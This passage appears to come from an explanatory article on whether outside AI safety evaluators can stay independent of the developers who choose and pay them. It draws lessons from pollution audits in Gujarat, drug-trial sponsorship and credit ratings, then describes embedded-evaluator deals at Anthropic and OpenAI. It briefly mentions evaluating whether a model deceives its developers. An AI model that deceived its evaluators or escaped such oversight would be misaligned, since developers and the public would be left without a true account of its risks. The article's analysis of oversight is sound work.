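- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. The plants also polluted less, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

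An AI developer that picks and pays its evaluator has the same kind of arrangement as an industrial plant had under Gujarat's old rules. But the Gujarat experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeated measurements. Measurements are also much easier to repeat for smoke, because a second technician can hold a probe in the same chimney, whereas AI evaluators don't yet agree on what a correct reading would be. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Evaluators might therefore miss a danger even if they are honest, and dishonesty would be harder to detect.

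Drug research shows that funding can matter even when a study looks sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

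The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. The bias may therefore enter when a company picks a weak drug to compare with its own, or when it decides which results to publish. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the difference without bias.

To judge whether an AI evaluator is independent, readers should look at who decides what it tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An evaluator can run every test correctly and still give false reassurance if the developer chose an easy topic or allowed a week for work that needs three months. Drug regulators have reduced a similar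 problem by making companies register many trials before they start. AI evaluators could likewise publish the agreed scope in advance, along with anything they asked for and didn't get.

The third comparison is with credit ratings, which are estimates for investors of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before it switched, and raised its ratings afterward. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain from being generous.

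The worst failure came later, with mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of those given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad models of the housing market contributed, but so did the agencies' dependence on a few banks that brought them a lot of this business and could take it elsewhere.

Evaluators of frontier AI have even fewer potential customers than the agencies that rated mortgage securities did. This makes the comparison worrying for companies like Irregular that sell to developers, and less so for METR, which takes no fees. Rating agencies can say in their defense that their ratings are worthless if investors stop believing them, and evaluators have the same reason to be honest. But reputational pressure works slowly, and it works best when errors become visible. A default exposes a bad bond rating within a few years,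 but nobody may ever find out that an evaluator wrongly cleared a model if the model never gets the chance to do harm.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After Amodei and Altman promised to embed outside evaluators in September 2026, the first one Anthropic named was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work directly, citing the work's urgency. Accenture employs the evaluators and is also Anthropic's commercial partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

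In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators had argued that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the usual warning, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it is less dependent than a small startup would be. But its managers still have a reason to avoid an unfavorable report that could hurt a growing line of business.

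METR's arrangement with Anthropic limits financial conflicts of interest. Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, using the company's computers, offices and internal tools, but METR still employs them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, and they may not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

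Reuters reports that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence in September. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Its final terms with METR were much less restrictive, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

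OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire in November. Transluce, a nonprofit, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is an interpretability company whose main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator and developer | Size or scope | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six employees | Redactions in set categories, no veto |
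| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Redactions, and OpenAI's confirmation of some staff accounts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks at first | No results on models used only internally |

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz agrees. He welcomes the agreements, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but points out that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

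The developer chose the evaluator in every case. SecureBio is the clearest example, because Anthropic said it would consider expanding the group's access and publication rights after its first review. A trial period is sensible when an outsider is handling secrets, but it also means that SecureBio writes its first report while hoping Anthropic will grant it more access and broader rights to publish.

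### Changing who chooses and who pays

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't pick its examiners, though it may well pay for them. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from fees on the national banks it supervises. Industry money is therefore less of a problem when a company can't withhold it or decide who receives it.

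The same approach could work for AI. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The sums would be small for an AI company. If Anthropic had paid a tenth of 1 percent of its compute and infrastructure spending into a pool in the first half of 2026, it would have contributed about $9 million, more than METR spent in all of 2024.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than collecting the money. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same readings, but few teams can investigate a frontier model, and each has its own specialty. A biosecurity group, for example, would be poorly suited to studying whether a model deceives its developers. An administrator could still choose at random among the two or three qualified teams. Another option, also used in the Gujarat experiment, needs fewer people: a second team repeats a random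 share of the tests.

Public funding avoids payments from developers, but governments have their own interests. A government that wants its companies to win an AI race may not welcome bad news about them. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and evaluators who depended on his administration might worry about contradicting him. METR's mix of private donors, a British institute and a European contract offers some protection, because those funders are unlikely to all want the same thing.

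Illinois' SB 315 requires frontier developers to get outside audits, which creates steady demand for evaluators. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to be audited. If developers can choose their auditors and negotiate the fees, they have a reason to look for lenient auditors, and requiring audits may only give those auditors more business.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws that address who is qualified to audit AI. One sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed the framework. He told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors who rely on large developers for revenue would be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff". A registry helps if the state removes auditors who do bad work, but a developer can still choose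 the least strict auditor on the list. Banks have chosen their regulators in a similar way. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that a more lenient federal agency would supervise it, and it nearly failed the following year.

Anthropic could give up some of its power to choose its reviewers without waiting for a law. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so as of August 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the trustees picked the reviewer and paid it from a budget that managers couldn't cut, the reviewer would have less reason to please the people it was examining. OpenAI's foundation could do the same, although most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

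None of these remedies addresses evaluators' future jobs. Koivula and Tlaie warn that people who assess a company may later go to work for it. An evaluator who earns a modest nonprofit salary and works every day among far better paid colleagues at Anthropic will already be aware of that possibility. Requiring evaluators to wait two years before joining a company they have examined would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the job less attractive, and METR already has trouble finding enough evaluators.
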